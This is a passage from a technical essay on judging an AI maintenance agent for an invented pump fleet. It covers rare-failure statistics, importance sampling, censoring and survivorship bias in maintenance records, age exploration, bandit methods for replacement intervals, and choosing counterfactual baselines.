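All these formulas assume that failures are independent. Suppose instead that bad batches of bearings cause severe pump failures in groups of four. The average is still two failures a year, but they now come as one group every two years on average, so the chance of a clean year rises from 13.5 percent to 61 percent. The rule of three then applies to groups. After one clean year, the upper limit is three groups a year, or 12 failures, which is 0.06 failures per pump-year instead of 0.015.

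The agent is itself a common cause of failure, because the same policy runs all 200 pumps. Suppose it misreads vibration during severe cold, which comes about once in five years. The chance of a year without such cold is 82 percent. In such a year, 200 pump-years without a failure would not test for this mistake, and neither would 2,000 pump-years from the same site.

If successes may not be independent, a longer clean record can justify less confidence than a shorter one. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, modelled software whose successes may come in runs. As the clean record grew, the worst-case confidence rose and then fell towards zero, because a very long clean run could also mean that conditions had stayed easy. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022)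 had reported a similar result for weak prior evidence. These are worst cases over many possible priors, so plant operators shouldn't treat good years as a bad sign, but they should vary the conditions of a trial rather than simply extend it.

The agent's actions also change conditions. Under the five-year limit, only 33 of the 200 pump-years in the first year involve bearings older than three years. The other 167 provide no evidence about the agent's change. If the older bearings have no severe failures, the upper bound on their severe failure rate is 3/33, or 0.09 per pump-year, which is three times the true rate of 0.03. At the true rate, they would get through the first year without a severe failure 37 percent of the time. An evaluator should therefore count only the pump-years in which the agent's choice differs from the old policy's.

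Updates cause a similar loss of evidence. If the supplier changes the agent every month, each version runs for about 17 pump-years, and a month without failures gives an upper limit of 0.18 failures per pump-year. To use the earlier months, the evaluator has to assume something about how the update changed the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the software.

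Zhao and colleagues calculated how much extra driving such doubts would require for their cars. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the evaluator is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the evaluator is 99 percent sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80 percent it needs 170 million. That is more than the old version needed from the start, because the old version began with 90 percent prior confidence in its own design and the new one doesn't. The pumps have an extra complication, because a bearing that one version neglects may fail under the next.

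### Making rare failures frequent in simulation

A simulator that behaves like the plant can provide thousands of pump-years of evidence overnight. Very rare failures still take a long time to appear, so the evaluator can use importance sampling, making failures artificially common and then correcting the results for the change.

Suppose a spill happens only if three independent things go wrong in the same week: a bearing seizes (probability 0.01), the safety switch fails (0.02) and a drain is blocked (0.005). The probability of a spill in a given week is the product of these probabilities, one in a million. Estimating it with a relative standard error of about 8 percent takes about 143 spills, which would require simulating about 143 million weeks.

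Now let the simulator give each of the three a probability of 0.5. A spill happens in one week out of eight, so 1,000 simulated weeks contain about 125. Each spill gets a weight, which is its true probability divided by its probability in the altered simulator:

$$\frac{0.01}{0.5}\times\frac{0.02}{0.5}\times\frac{0.005}{0.5}=0.000008.$$

The estimate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of weeks, $125\times0.000008/1{,}000$, or one in a million. The standard error is again about 8 percent, from 1,000 weeks instead of 143 million. In general, if $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ the altered one, then

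$$P_p(\text{failure})=E_q\!\left[\mathbf{1}\{\text{failure}\}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right],$$

as long as $q$ gives some probability to every failure that is possible under $p$.

The method can give a badly wrong estimate when a failure has a cause that nobody thought of. Suppose a technician fits the wrong seal in two weeks out of a million, and the pump then always spills. The true probability of a spill is now three in a million, but the altered simulator doesn't make wrong seals any more common. In 998 out of 1,000 attempts, the 1,000 simulated weeks would contain no wrong seal. The estimate would be about one in a million, a third of the truth, and its small standard error would make it look reliable. In the remaining attempts, one spill with a huge weight would make the estimate hundreds of times too high, on average. An evaluator who makes only one attempt doesn't benefit from the method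 being right on average over many.

Long sequences of events cause a different problem. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) studies two queues in a row, where the failure is an overflow. The standard method makes jobs arrive faster than the stations can serve them until the queues overflow, then restores the normal rates. Each run's weight is the product of one ratio per step. If each ratio were only 1.1, the weight after 100 steps would be nearly 14,000, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. Zhao and Chen instead weighted individual states, using a neural network to learn how much more often the real system is in each state over the long run than the altered one. Their estimates had lower errors than those from the standard method. An agent that makes daily decisions for years would produce much longer products than these queues, which also makes such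 weights difficult to apply to old maintenance logs.

### Rare outputs and costly steps

A language-model agent has a source of rare failures that a fixed rule lacks, because it picks its words partly at random. It may give a sensible answer to the same request a million times and then order the wrong job. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such outputs occur. They altered the parameters of a copy of the model until the rare output became common, sampled from the copy, and weighted each result by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it than the copy.

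The method was tested on more than 300 events whose true probabilities had been estimated separately, some as rare as one in a billion. For one group with probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, it was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling, including the computation needed to alter the model. On the smaller of the two models tested, 128 samples were enough to get most estimates for events rarer than $10^{-7}$ within a factor of about 16. This is precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-billion one, but not to show that an update has halved the risk.

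The models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the researchers chose events they could check, such as whether particular words appeared. A harmful work order can take many forms, and the altered copy may learn to produce only the easiest ones. This is the same fault as the overlooked wrong seal, and Yang and colleagues call it under-coverage. They added a penalty for moving too far from the original model and monitored how unequal the weights became. However, the weights can look stable because the missing kind of failure never appeared. The method also holds the request fixed, so it leaves out failures that depend on an unusual request or sensor reading.

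Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, instead looked for the steps of a process where extra tests are most useful for estimating CVaR, the average over the worst cases. Their method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen situation. A small pilot first tries every combination of situation and action equally often. The method uses the results to estimate how strongly the uncertainty about each combination affects the worst-case average, then allocates most of the remaining tests in proportion to that effect. In a plant, that might mean testing the moments after a vibration alarm rather than months of normal running.

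On CliffWalking, a standard grid problem in which a wrong step leads off a cliff, the mean squared error was 76 percent lower than with the same amount of testing in complete runs, and 41 percent lower than with a method that tested the most frequently visited situations. For language models that reviewed answers to financial questions in six steps, complete runs had 2.4 to 3.4 times the error of a more cautious version.

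The researchers developed that cautious version because a short pilot can miss a rare disaster. If an action causes a fire once in 1,000 tries, there is a 98 percent chance that a pilot with 20 tries will have no fires, and the method may then give that action very few further tests. The cautious version bases half of the test allocation on how often each situation comes up. This protects common situations, but a rare situation that was harmless in the pilot can still get too few tests.

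### Extrapolating from the worst test results

Evaluators can also learn from tests without failures by measuring how close each one came to failing. Schwarzer and Niekum describe a method for language models that Jones and colleagues published in 2025. Each test gets a risk score, such as the probability of a harmful answer, on a suitable scale. With $M$ tests, roughly a fraction $i/(M+1)$ of cases exceed the $i$-th highest score. When the logarithm of that fraction is plotted against the score, the points for the highest scores often lie close to a straight line. An evaluator with 1,000 tests can extend this line to estimate the highest score in a million cases.

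This method assumes the line stays straight and the tests include the kinds of cases that cause the worst scores. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) showed in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* how the second assumption can fail. If one request in 100 million triggers a failure, a million tests will probably contain none, while ten billion real uses will contain about a hundred. They also tried the method on toxic messages from real users, scoring each message by the probability that the reply starts with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst scores for all eleven language models.

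Schwarzer and Niekum then trained models to make the forecast more accurate. The squared error fell about 60-fold in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and 14-fold in a grid world with rare traps. In the grid world, ordinary training for better performance reduced the error by a similar amount. On the toxic messages, a version of the training that changes the model as little as possible typically reduced the error about threefold. The training needs examples of the rare cases, or at least of cases that affect the model in the same way, so it can't improve the forecast for kinds of failure that the examples don't cover.

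For the pumps, the score could be the amount of wear on each bearing when it is removed. A few hundred worn bearings might then give a reasonable estimate of the worst wear among 10,000, even if none had seized. But if they all came from sound batches, the estimate would apply only to sound batches.

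## How maintenance records hide the failures that matter

Maintenance determines what gets into a plant's records, so even ten years of them can be misleading evidence about its bearings. It distorts the records in four common ways. Right censoring means that a part's record ends before the part fails, so the plant knows only a lower limit on its life. Left truncation means that parts that failed before record-keeping began are missing. Condition-dependent censoring happens when staff remove the parts that look closest to failure. The selective labels problem is that a decision determines which outcomes anybody sees. When staff replace a bearing, for example, nobody learns whether it would have failed.

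All four are related to survivorship bias, the mistake of treating the cases that passed some selection as if they were all the cases. The best-known example comes from Abraham Wald, a statistician who studied damage to military aircraft in 1943. Returning planes rarely had hits to the engine, because planes hit there tended not to return.

Wald could estimate the danger of a hit because he knew how many planes had taken off. In one of his worked examples, 400 planes fly out and 380 return: 320 without a hit, 32 with one, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. Suppose that a plane survives each hit with the same probability $q$, and that planes without hits always return. If $A_j$ planes return with $j$ hits, then $A_j/q^j$ planes would have taken $j$ hits had the hits been harmless. These numbers must add up to the 80 planes that did not return unhit:

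$$\frac{32}{q}+\frac{20}{q^2}+\frac{4}{q^3}+\frac{2}{q^4}+\frac{2}{q^5}=80.$$

The solution is $q\approx0.85$, so a hit brought a plane down about 15 percent of the time, although none of the 102 hits on the returning planes had done so.

### Bearings that leave before they fail

In the invented pump fleet, the cheapest policy is to replace bearings at 3.4 years. Out of 1,000 new bearings, about 109 fail before that age, and staff remove the other 891 while they still work. The true mean life is 8.9 years, but the two obvious ways of estimating it from the records give badly wrong answers.

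The bearings that failed lasted about 2.2 years on average. This average can never exceed 3.4 years, however good the bearings are. If the plant replaced them at two years instead, the same bearings would appear to last 1.3 years on average.

The other obvious estimate is total running time divided by the number of failures. The 1,000 bearings run for a total of 3,273 years with 109 failures, which gives about 30 years. This estimate counts the bearings that staff removed, but it is correct only if the hazard rate is constant. Here the hazard rate rises with age, and the records cover only the early years, when few bearings fail.

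The plant's records show exactly how long each failed bearing lasted, but not how long the others would have lasted. Wald had the reverse problem, with full information about the aircraft that returned and very little about those that were lost.

A survival likelihood uses both kinds of record. Let $f(t)$ be the probability density of failure at age $t$, with $S(t)$ the survival function as before. A bearing that failed at age $t_i$ contributes $f(t_i)$. A bearing removed at age $t_i$ contributes $S(t_i)$, because all we know is that it lasted at least that long:

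$$L=\prod_{\text{failed}} f(t_i)\;\prod_{\text{removed}} S(t_i).$$

The estimate is the lifetime curve that maximizes $L$. For a Weibull distribution with shape 2, the square of the estimated scale is the sum of all the squared running times divided by the number of failures. The removed bearings contribute $891\times3.4^2$, or about 10,300, to the sum, and the failed ones contribute about 620. Dividing the total by the 109 failures gives about 100, so the scale is 10 years and the mean life is 8.9 years, as it should be.

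That calculation took the shape as known. With other shapes, the same records give very different results:

| Assumed Weibull shape | Estimated mean life (years) | Share that fail by 3.4 years | Share that fail by 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard rate) | 30.0 | 11% | 18% |
| 2 (the true shape) | 8.9 | 11% | 30% |
| 3 | 6.2 | 11% | 47% |

The three curves match up to 3.4 years, where the plant has data, but diverge widely for the six-year rule that an agent might propose. The ages at failure help to choose between them, because a steeper hazard rate puts more of the failures close to the limit. With 109 failures, the 95 percent interval for the shape parameter runs from about 1.6 to 2.4, which rules out the two wrong curves. But the fleet has only about seven failures a year, so collecting 109 takes 16 years. After 18 months and ten failures, the interval runs from roughly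 0.8 to 3.2, and all three curves are still possible.

The Kaplan-Meier method doesn't require choosing a shape for the survival curve. At each age where a failure occurs, it calculates the fraction of bearings still running that survive, then multiplies these fractions together. For these bearings it gives 89 percent survival at 3.4 years and no estimate for later ages. This is less convenient than a Weibull curve, but it makes clear where the evidence ends.

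Both methods also rely on the entries being true, and they may not be. Reliabilityweb's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance and Enterprise Asset Management Systems (EAM)* describes a British utility whose records regularly showed 100 percent of scheduled work as done when staff had done only about 25 percent. The craftspeople had judged most of the tasks useless or harmful and skipped them. If skipped jobs like these included bearing replacements, the records would show new bearings where old ones were still running, and wear-out failures would look like early failures of new parts.

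### Parts that failed before the records began

Suppose another plant started 1,000 pumps with the same type of bearing and set up its maintenance database five years later. The plant runs every bearing until it fails. About 221 bearings failed before the database existed, so it doesn't include them. The other 779 last 10.5 years on average, which makes the bearings look better than they are. The database would also miss any manufacturing fault that makes bearings fail in their first year.

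This is the closest of the four distortions to Wald's lost planes, but Wald knew that 20 planes had not returned, while the plant's database doesn't show that 221 bearings are missing. The correction uses only what happened to each bearing after it entered the records. A bearing that was already $\tau$ years old at that point contributes $f(t)/S(\tau)$ to the likelihood if it later failed at age $t$, and $S(t)/S(\tau)$ if it was still running at age $t$. With the right shape, this brings the estimate back to 8.9 years.

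Maintenance records can also have gaps within the period they appear to cover. The US Navy's maintenance database omits repairs made during a submarine's overhaul, according to an analysis of submarine components on Reliabilityweb. Reporting starts only when the boat is delivered to the fleet. An analyst who doesn't know this would count the overhaul as a period without failures.

Hong, Meeker and McCalley (2009), in *Prediction of Remaining Life of Power Transformers*, had to deal with both truncation and censoring. An American energy company wanted to know how many of its high-voltage transformers would fail over the next ten years. Some dated from the 1930s, but the company had careful records only from 1980. Of the 710 transformers in the data, 62 had failed by March 2008 and 648 were still in service. The company had installed 441 of the 710 before 1980, and it had no information about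 any others that had failed before then.

The researchers used the likelihood above, with the correction for truncation. A transformer installed in 1950 that failed in 1995 contributes $f(45)/S(30)$, because it could be in the data only if it had survived its first 30 years. They fitted separate curves to older and newer designs because the company's engineers believed manufacturers had built the older ones with larger safety margins. The hazard rate rose slowly for the old group, with a Weibull shape of about 2, and much faster for the new group, with a shape of about 5.

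Several results depended on engineering judgement rather than data. Seven transformers had failed within five years of installation. When the researchers included them as ordinary failures, the hazard rate looked roughly constant, which contradicted what engineers knew about how paper insulation ages. They therefore treated the seven as censored at the time of failure, because they judged that manufacturing defects had caused the failures and that no defective units remained in the fleet. This is reasonable for forecasting how the surviving transformers will age, but it would be a mistake for an agent that decides whether to install new ones, because replacements can have the same defects.

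The correction failed for one manufacturer. Of its 28 transformers, 27 dated from before 1980 and six had failed. The estimated shape parameter was 0.51, which would mean that transformers become much less likely to fail as they age. Hong and colleagues blamed the extreme truncation and excluded this manufacturer when they fitted the curves. For the remaining groups of old transformers, the estimated age by which 63 percent would fail ranged from 93 to 158 years, far older than any transformer in the data. The standard errors were between a third and two thirds of the estimates.

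Although the ten-year forecasts needed less extrapolation, those for the newer designs became noticeably more optimistic when the researchers replaced the Weibull curve with a lognormal one. There were too few failures to fit the model on early data and test it on later data, so they checked it against the same failures they had used to build it. All 648 transformers that had not failed were still in service, so the data contained none that the company had retired in working order. If the company had retired weak transformers early and left them out of its records, the estimated lives would be too long.

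### Removal because of condition

The likelihood assigns a removed bearing the same risk of later failure as bearings of its age that stayed in service. This is correct if staff replace every bearing at 3.4 years, but not if they replace only the ones that vibrate.

Suppose a plant sets no age limit for its bearings and relies on quarterly vibration checks, which in the earlier example caught 62 percent of bearings in time for staff to replace them. If an analyst enters these replacements as ordinary censored records, the estimated hazard rate at every age is 38 percent of the true rate, and the estimated mean life is 14.3 years instead of 8.9.

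An analyst can't detect the error from the bearings' ages alone, however many are recorded, because a fleet of better bearings removed at random would produce the same ages. The plant needs to know why staff removed each part. If the work orders give the reason, the analyst can count a bearing removed for high vibration as a failure that would have happened a few weeks later. This slightly overestimates the hazard rate because some of the alarms were false, so the true rate lies between this estimate and the one that treats removals as random.

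The figure of 14.3 years is valid for bearings that are checked quarterly, where only 38 percent of failures come as a surprise. An agent might mistake the figure for a property of the bearings themselves and cancel the checks to save money. Failures in service would then become 2.6 times as frequent.

Maintenance records can miss the worst bearing failures because plants replace damaged bearings before they fail. Abraham Wald identified a similar gap in data on Second World War bombers, since planes hit in the engine were less likely to return and be counted. Because a plant removes the bearings itself, it can record the reason, which was not possible for the lost planes. Plants also tend to do more maintenance on machines in worse condition, which can make maintenance appear to be associated with failure when machines are compared. This is known as confounding by indication.

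### Outcomes that never happen

Selective labels are a separate problem because they affect the scoring of an agent's predictions, even if its estimate of bearing life is perfect. Suppose, as before, that 20 of 1,000 bearings are about to fail and that a model raises 15 alarms, 12 of them correct. In a test where nobody acts on the alarms, an evaluator can count the 12 correct ones. But if plant staff replace all 15 bearings, the records show eight failures, all among bearings without an alarm. The records would also show no failures among the flagged bearings if the model had raised its 15 alarms at random.

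Retraining on these records can make the model worse. If the software labels each replaced bearing "did not fail", the new version learns from 15 examples that bearings with high vibration do not fail. The more successful the old version was, the more misleading these labels are. Leaving the 15 out is safer, but then the training data contain hardly any bearings in bad condition.

When a plant replaces a bearing before it fails, there is no failure to find, whereas Wald's missing planes had actually been lost and someone could in principle have found the wrecks. The plant can recover some information about whether bearings would have failed by leaving a few in service despite an alarm, or by examining the ones it removed.

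### Resnikoff's argument and the airlines' answer

In 1978, the mathematician Howard Resnikoff argued that maintenance planners can't base their policies on data about critical failures, because maintenance is meant to prevent those failures and a plant with enough of them to analyse has already failed at it. A Reliabilityweb article makes the same argument about modern maintenance databases. It adds that companies often redesign or replace equipment after a serious failure, so the few failures on record may involve equipment that no longer exists. In its author's experience, most companies begin a reliability programme with about 30 percent hard data and 70 percent knowledge and experience.

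The argument holds for failure counts, since no amount of waiting under the 3.4-year rule will show how often five-year-old bearings fail. But it leaves out that parts can show how worn they are without failing, as the airlines had already found. According to GlobalSpec's *Applied Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, when mechanics overhauled early jet engines in the late 1950s and early 1960s, many components showed virtually no deterioration.

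*Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a report the US Department of Defense commissioned from United Airlines, sets out a way of planning maintenance. It includes age exploration, which addresses Resnikoff's problem directly. The airline lets a few units run past the current limit, then takes them apart and looks for wear. If they are sound, it raises the limit for the rest of the fleet and lets the next sample run longer. If they show wear, it keeps or lowers the limit, ideally before any unit has failed. The US aviation regulator's guidance, *AC 120-113* (FAA, 2016), still covers programmes that operators use to extend the time an engine stays in service.

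The plant could try this on 20 pumps, leaving their bearings in for an extra year, until they are 4.4 years old. A bearing that has reached 3.4 years has a 7.5 percent chance of failing in the following year, so the plant should expect 1.5 failures. About a third of failures are severe, which makes half a severe failure on average. Extending the limit for all 200 pumps at once would risk ten times as many failures. The plant can reduce the risk further by measuring vibration on the 20 pumps every two weeks, which gives it several chances to catch a failing bearing during its eight weeks of warning.

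Twenty bearings are too few to judge by failures alone. There is a 21 percent chance that none of them fails, and even that result would show with 95 percent confidence only that the risk of failure in that year is below about 14 percent. Measuring wear makes the small sample useful because each bearing then provides a number rather than a yes or no. The sample should also be random, because if staff pick the pumps that run most smoothly, they will learn only how long the best bearings last.

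Age exploration works only for failures that develop visibly, so it reveals little about a seal that cracks without warning or a fault that affects one bearing in 10,000. Resnikoff's argument still applies in full to such failures, which include many of the severe ones that matter most.

### Replacement intervals as a bandit problem

Recent research treats choosing a maintenance interval as a bandit problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds. Trying an interval has a cost and provides some information, and the aim is to find the cheapest interval without spending too much on the others. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (Ganesaraman and Kulkarni, 2026) extends earlier work on single machines to a fleet under block replacement, a policy in which staff replace each part when it fails and replace all the parts together at fixed intervals, regardless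 of age.

Their simplest method tries each interval once and then keeps a score for each. After $t$ decisions in total, the score for interval $k$ is

$$\hat c_k-b\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_k}},$$

where $\hat c_k$ is its average cost per unit of time so far, $n_k$ is the number of times the plant has used it, and $b$ is the cost if every machine fails in every period. The plant always uses the interval with the lowest score. Intervals with few tries get a large deduction, so the method keeps returning to them until it is fairly sure that they cost more.

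A second version also uses long maintenance cycles as evidence about shorter ones. The first three years of a five-year cycle show what would have happened with a three-year interval, but a three-year cycle provides no information about years four and five. The method therefore needs to try intervals that are too short only a limited number of times, however long it runs, but it has to keep testing those that are too long. For the same reason, an agent that only ever shortens intervals can't discover that it has shortened them too much.

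Regret is the total extra cost compared with always using the best interval. In both versions it grows only with the logarithm of the number of cycles, which is the best possible rate for the basic problem. This rate helps less with bearings, because each cycle takes years. If a failure costs 10 units, $b$ for 200 pumps is 2,000 units a year. After ten three-year cycles at the same interval, the deduction would still be about 1,400 units a year, while the actual cost is about 125, so even after 30 years the scores would give the plant almost no information.

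A third method uses the data much better by applying Kaplan-Meier to all the failed and removed parts. It calculates the cost of each interval from the resulting curve and picks the cheapest. It consistently beat the bandit methods in Ganesaraman and Kulkarni's numerical experiments. However, it still assumes that part lifetimes are independent and follow an unchanging distribution, and the curve still stops at the oldest observed age.

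None of these methods limits severe failures. They count a spill as a cost like any other, and the version with free observations can start with one cycle at the longest interval allowed. If that interval were six years, the pump fleet would have about 64 bearing failures in the first cycle, about 21 of them severe, compared with 12 severe ones in six years under the old three-year rule. Age exploration gathers the same kind of information more slowly, but it puts only a few pumps at risk.

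### Opening up replaced parts

Of every 1,000 bearings, 891 leave the fleet still working. They are the cheapest source of the missing information, but most plants scrap them. A technician who cuts one open can measure wear and look for cracks. A bearing with a deep crack at 3.4 years was close to failure, so its record is nearly as informative as that of a failed bearing. One with an undamaged surface probably had years left.

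Estimating a bearing's remaining life from its wear requires knowing how fast the wear progresses. The most direct way to find out is to run removed bearings to failure on a test rig, where a seized bearing can't cause a spill. Reliabilityweb recommends testing replaced parts this way when a company needs statistical forecasts of their life. If 30 of the removed bearings ran for the equivalent of another five years, about 13 would fail, all at ages beyond any in the plant's own records. A rig can compress those years by running at a higher load or speed, but the result then depends on an assumption about how load affects wear. The rig also doesn't reproduce the plant's dirt, misalignment and careless starts, and removal can damage a sound bearing.

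Inspection also recovers some of the labels that replacement destroyed. If a technician opens the 15 bearings that triggered an alarm and finds damage in 12, the evaluator can estimate how often alarms are right. The technician should also open a random sample of the bearings that didn't trigger an alarm, preferably without knowing which bearings did. Otherwise the evaluator won't know how often bearings of that age have similar damage without triggering an alarm.

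Technicians often examine a replaced part and write "no fault found". This is the expected result for a bearing that staff replaced because of its age, and it isn't a sign of a bad policy. If an agent replaced the part because of an alarm, the alarm may have been false. But it's also possible that the fault appears only when the part is hot or under load, that the test can't detect it, or that the real fault is in a neighbouring part, such as a loose cable.

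A workshop test that misses faults makes a good agent look worse than it is. Suppose an agent flags 15 bearings, 12 of which are bad, and the test detects 70 percent of real faults and never reports a fault in a sound part. On average, the test would confirm 8.4 of the bad bearings, and the other 6.6 of the 15 would come back as "no fault found". The agent would seem to be right 56 percent of the time instead of 80. The plant could recover the true count of 12 by dividing 8.4 by 0.7, but it can know the 70 percent detection rate only if it has tested the workshop on parts with known faults.

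The machine's behaviour after the repair is further evidence. If the pump's vibration returns to normal with the new bearing, the old one was probably at fault, even if the workshop found no fault in it. If the vibration continues, the agent probably replaced the wrong part. Tracking serial numbers also helps, because a part that has come back from three different machines with "no fault found" very likely has a fault that the test misses. Without such checks, it is safest to record a part with no fault found as a censored life, along with the reason for its removal, rather than label the alarm false.

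## Estimating what would have happened without the agent

Opening a replaced bearing can show whether one alarm was right. To judge the agent as a whole, the plant also has to estimate how the same pumps would have performed over the same period under the old policy.

Statisticians express this with potential outcomes. Let $Y_i(1)$ be the cost of pump $i$ over a year if the agent makes the decisions, and $Y_i(0)$ its cost if the old policy does. The effect of the agent on that pump is $Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)$, but only one of the two costs occurs. *A maturity framework for data driven maintenance* (2024) makes the same point about single maintenance decisions, noting that validating one would require observing the effect of every option, while we can observe only the effect of the option taken.

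Averages are easier to estimate. If chance decides which pumps the agent controls, those pumps and the rest would have cost about the same on average under the old policy. The average cost of the pumps still under that policy is therefore an estimate of what the agent's pumps would have cost on average without it. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed random assignment for this purpose in 1935. A plant that hasn't randomised needs some other counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what would have happened to the same equipment under another policy.

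### Four common baselines

The usual choices are last year's figures, the rule that the agent replaced, the plant's human planners, and running every machine to failure. The choice can reverse the verdict. Take the agent from earlier that raised the replacement age of bearings from three years to six:

| Baseline | Baseline cost per pump per year | Agent's cost per pump per year | Apparent saving |
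|---|---|---|---|
| Running to failure, long run | 1.128 | 0.695 | 38% |
| Last year's figures, after the agent's first year | 0.61 | 0.39 | 36% |
| The three-year rule, long run | 0.609 | 0.695 | −14% |

An agent's savings usually look largest against a baseline of running machines until they fail, which few plants with expensive failures would do. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (Dhande, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on synthetic records of 10,000 machine tools, and the best cut costs by 70.8 percent compared with running to failure. That baseline cost 1.65 million dollars, from 66 failures at 25,000 dollars each. A false alarm cost about a fiftieth as much as a missed failure, or about 500 dollars. Since 3.3 percent of the machines failed, 66 failures imply about 2,000 machines. If a service costs the same as a false alarm, servicing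 all 2,000 without a model would cost 1 million dollars, nearly 40 percent less than running to failure.

The rule the agent replaced is a better baseline, provided it matches what staff did. The written rule may be to replace bearings at three years, while experienced mechanics also change any bearing that sounds rough. A simulation of the written rule leaves out those extra replacements, so it makes the old practice look worse than it was. A rule also gets worse with time if nobody updates it for new equipment.

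Comparisons with human planners are biased when the agent passes its difficult cases to them. If easy repairs take 4 hours and hard ones 20, an agent that keeps only the easy ones will look five times faster than the planners even if it is no better at either kind. The evaluator should count every case the agent received, including those it handed over.

### Improvements that would have happened anyway

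Last year's figures are also a poor baseline because companies tend to try a new agent where things have been going badly. Suppose a company has ten identical plants, each averaging two severe failures a year. By chance alone, the worst plant in any given year will have had about 4.4 failures on average. The following year, that plant will average two again. This fall is called regression to the mean, and an agent installed at the plant on 1 January would get the credit for it.

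The equipment may also be newer than before. Suppose staff use a long shutdown to fit new bearings to all 200 pumps just before the agent takes over. With the bearing lives assumed earlier, the fleet can expect about two failures in the next year instead of the usual six, and about ten in the third year, whoever makes the decisions. Comparing bearings of the same age would show no change in either year.

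### Avoided failures

Some savings reports use no baseline and count every alarm as an "avoided failure". In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 bearings were about to fail, and Model Y raised 58 alarms, 18 of them correct. If a failure costs 10 units and a replacement costs 1, crediting each alarm with 9 units gives a saving of 522 units.

Forty of those bearings would have kept running. Compared with doing nothing, the model prevented 18 failures and required 58 replacements, for a net gain of 122 units. But the plant previously relied on quarterly vibration checks, which would have caught about 12 of the 20 failing bearings, for a total cost of about 89 units, not counting the checks. The model's total was 78, so the real saving was about 11 units, a fiftieth of the claim.

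A fairer count of avoided failures multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{alarms}\times\text{share correct}\times\text{share the old policy would have missed}=58\times0.31\times0.38\approx 7.$$

The plant can estimate the share of alarms that were correct by inspecting the parts it removed. It cannot observe what share of those faults the old policy would have missed, but records from before the plant used the agent may give a rough figure if the checks were done as recorded.

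### When servicing seems to cause failures

Comparing serviced machines with unserviced ones over the same period avoids the problems of last year's figures, but it runs into confounding by indication, because staff tend to service the machines in worse condition. The following invented records cover 1,000 machines for a year:

| Machines | Failures among serviced machines | Failures among unserviced machines |
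|---|---|---|
| Newer | 1 of 50 (2%) | 18 of 450 (4%) |
| Older | 45 of 450 (10%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| All | 46 of 500 (9.2%) | 28 of 500 (5.6%) |

Servicing halves the risk in both age groups. Yet in the bottom row the serviced machines fail more often, because nine out of ten of them are old. An agent that learned from the bottom row would infer that servicing makes machines less reliable and would stop servicing them.

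To correct for age, the evaluator calculates the risk within each age group and then averages over the ages of the whole fleet:

$$P(\text{failure if serviced})=\sum_a P(\text{failure}\mid\text{serviced},\,a)\,P(a).$$

Half the machines are old, so the risk is 6 percent if staff service every machine and 12 percent if they service none. *A Structural Causal Model for Electronic Device Reliability* (2025) uses the same kind of correction to estimate how design choices affect device lifetimes.

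The correction works only for causes that somebody recorded. If mechanics service the pumps that sound rough but don't record the sound, grouping by age leaves some of the bias in place. *Understanding Deterioration Random Effects for Causal Discovery in Infrastructure Management* (2026) addresses part of this problem by using each pump's inspections to estimate a separate deterioration rate, which includes differences that no recorded variable explains. This helps with a pump that has always worn quickly, but not with one that has only just started to sound rough.

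*Multivariate assessment of a repair program for a New York City electrical grid* (Passonneau, Tomar and colleagues, 2012) is an early study, using real outcomes, of whether repairs after inspections prevented later service disruptions. Inspections ran on a five-year cycle, and structures with known problems tended to come first. The researchers therefore estimated each structure's probability of being repaired in a given year, called its propensity, and used it to adjust for this selection. Repairs were more beneficial early in the cycle, as one would expect if the worst structures came first.

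### An early causal study of service contracts

In *Prescriptive Maintenance with Causal Machine Learning*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) also used the estimated effects to choose how much maintenance each machine should get. Their data covered more than 4,000 contracts under which a manufacturer serviced its customers' machines for a fixed price, and included each machine's type, age, running hours and frequency of preventive maintenance. The average costs, rescaled for confidentiality, were 73 euros for a preventive visit, 104 for a failure and 207 for an overhaul.

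The method first trains two neural networks against each other. One generates estimates of the outcomes a contract would have had at other maintenance frequencies, and the other learns to distinguish these estimates from the recorded outcomes. A third network then learns from both to predict failures and overhauls at any frequency, so the provider can choose the cheapest frequency for each machine.

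Testing this requires knowing what would have happened at every frequency, which no records contain. The researchers therefore kept the real contracts and maintenance frequencies but simulated the outcomes. For contract $i$ with characteristics $x_i$ and maintenance frequency $t$, the number of failures per period was

$$f_i(t)=9\,\sigma\!\left(v^\top x_i-\tfrac{1}{10}\,\sigma(w^\top x_i)\,t+\epsilon\right),$$

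where $v$ and $w$ are random weights, $\epsilon$ is noise and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A similar formula gave the number of overhauls. Over five runs, the average cost relative to the best possible frequency was:

| Policy | Cost relative to the ideal |
|---|---|
| Individual frequencies, adjusted for past selection | 1.07 |
| Individual frequencies, unadjusted | 1.11 |
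| One frequency for all machines, adjusted | 1.24 |

Most of the gain came from treating machines individually. Adjusting for selection added only four percentage points, partly because the unadjusted network also received each machine's age and other characteristics, so it could already compare similar machines to some extent. When the researchers simulated random maintenance frequencies, the two individual policies did about equally well. The difference between them grew as past maintenance depended more on the machine.

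The method rests on three assumptions, and Vanderschueren, Boute and colleagues, in *Optimizing the preventive maintenance frequency with causal machine learning*, the later journal version, give an example of how each can fail:

- Consistency: the machine received the maintenance that the records describe. This fails if customers skip visits.
- Overlap: every kind of machine had some chance of every frequency. This fails if machines over five years old always get at least ten visits per period, because nothing then shows how they do with fewer.
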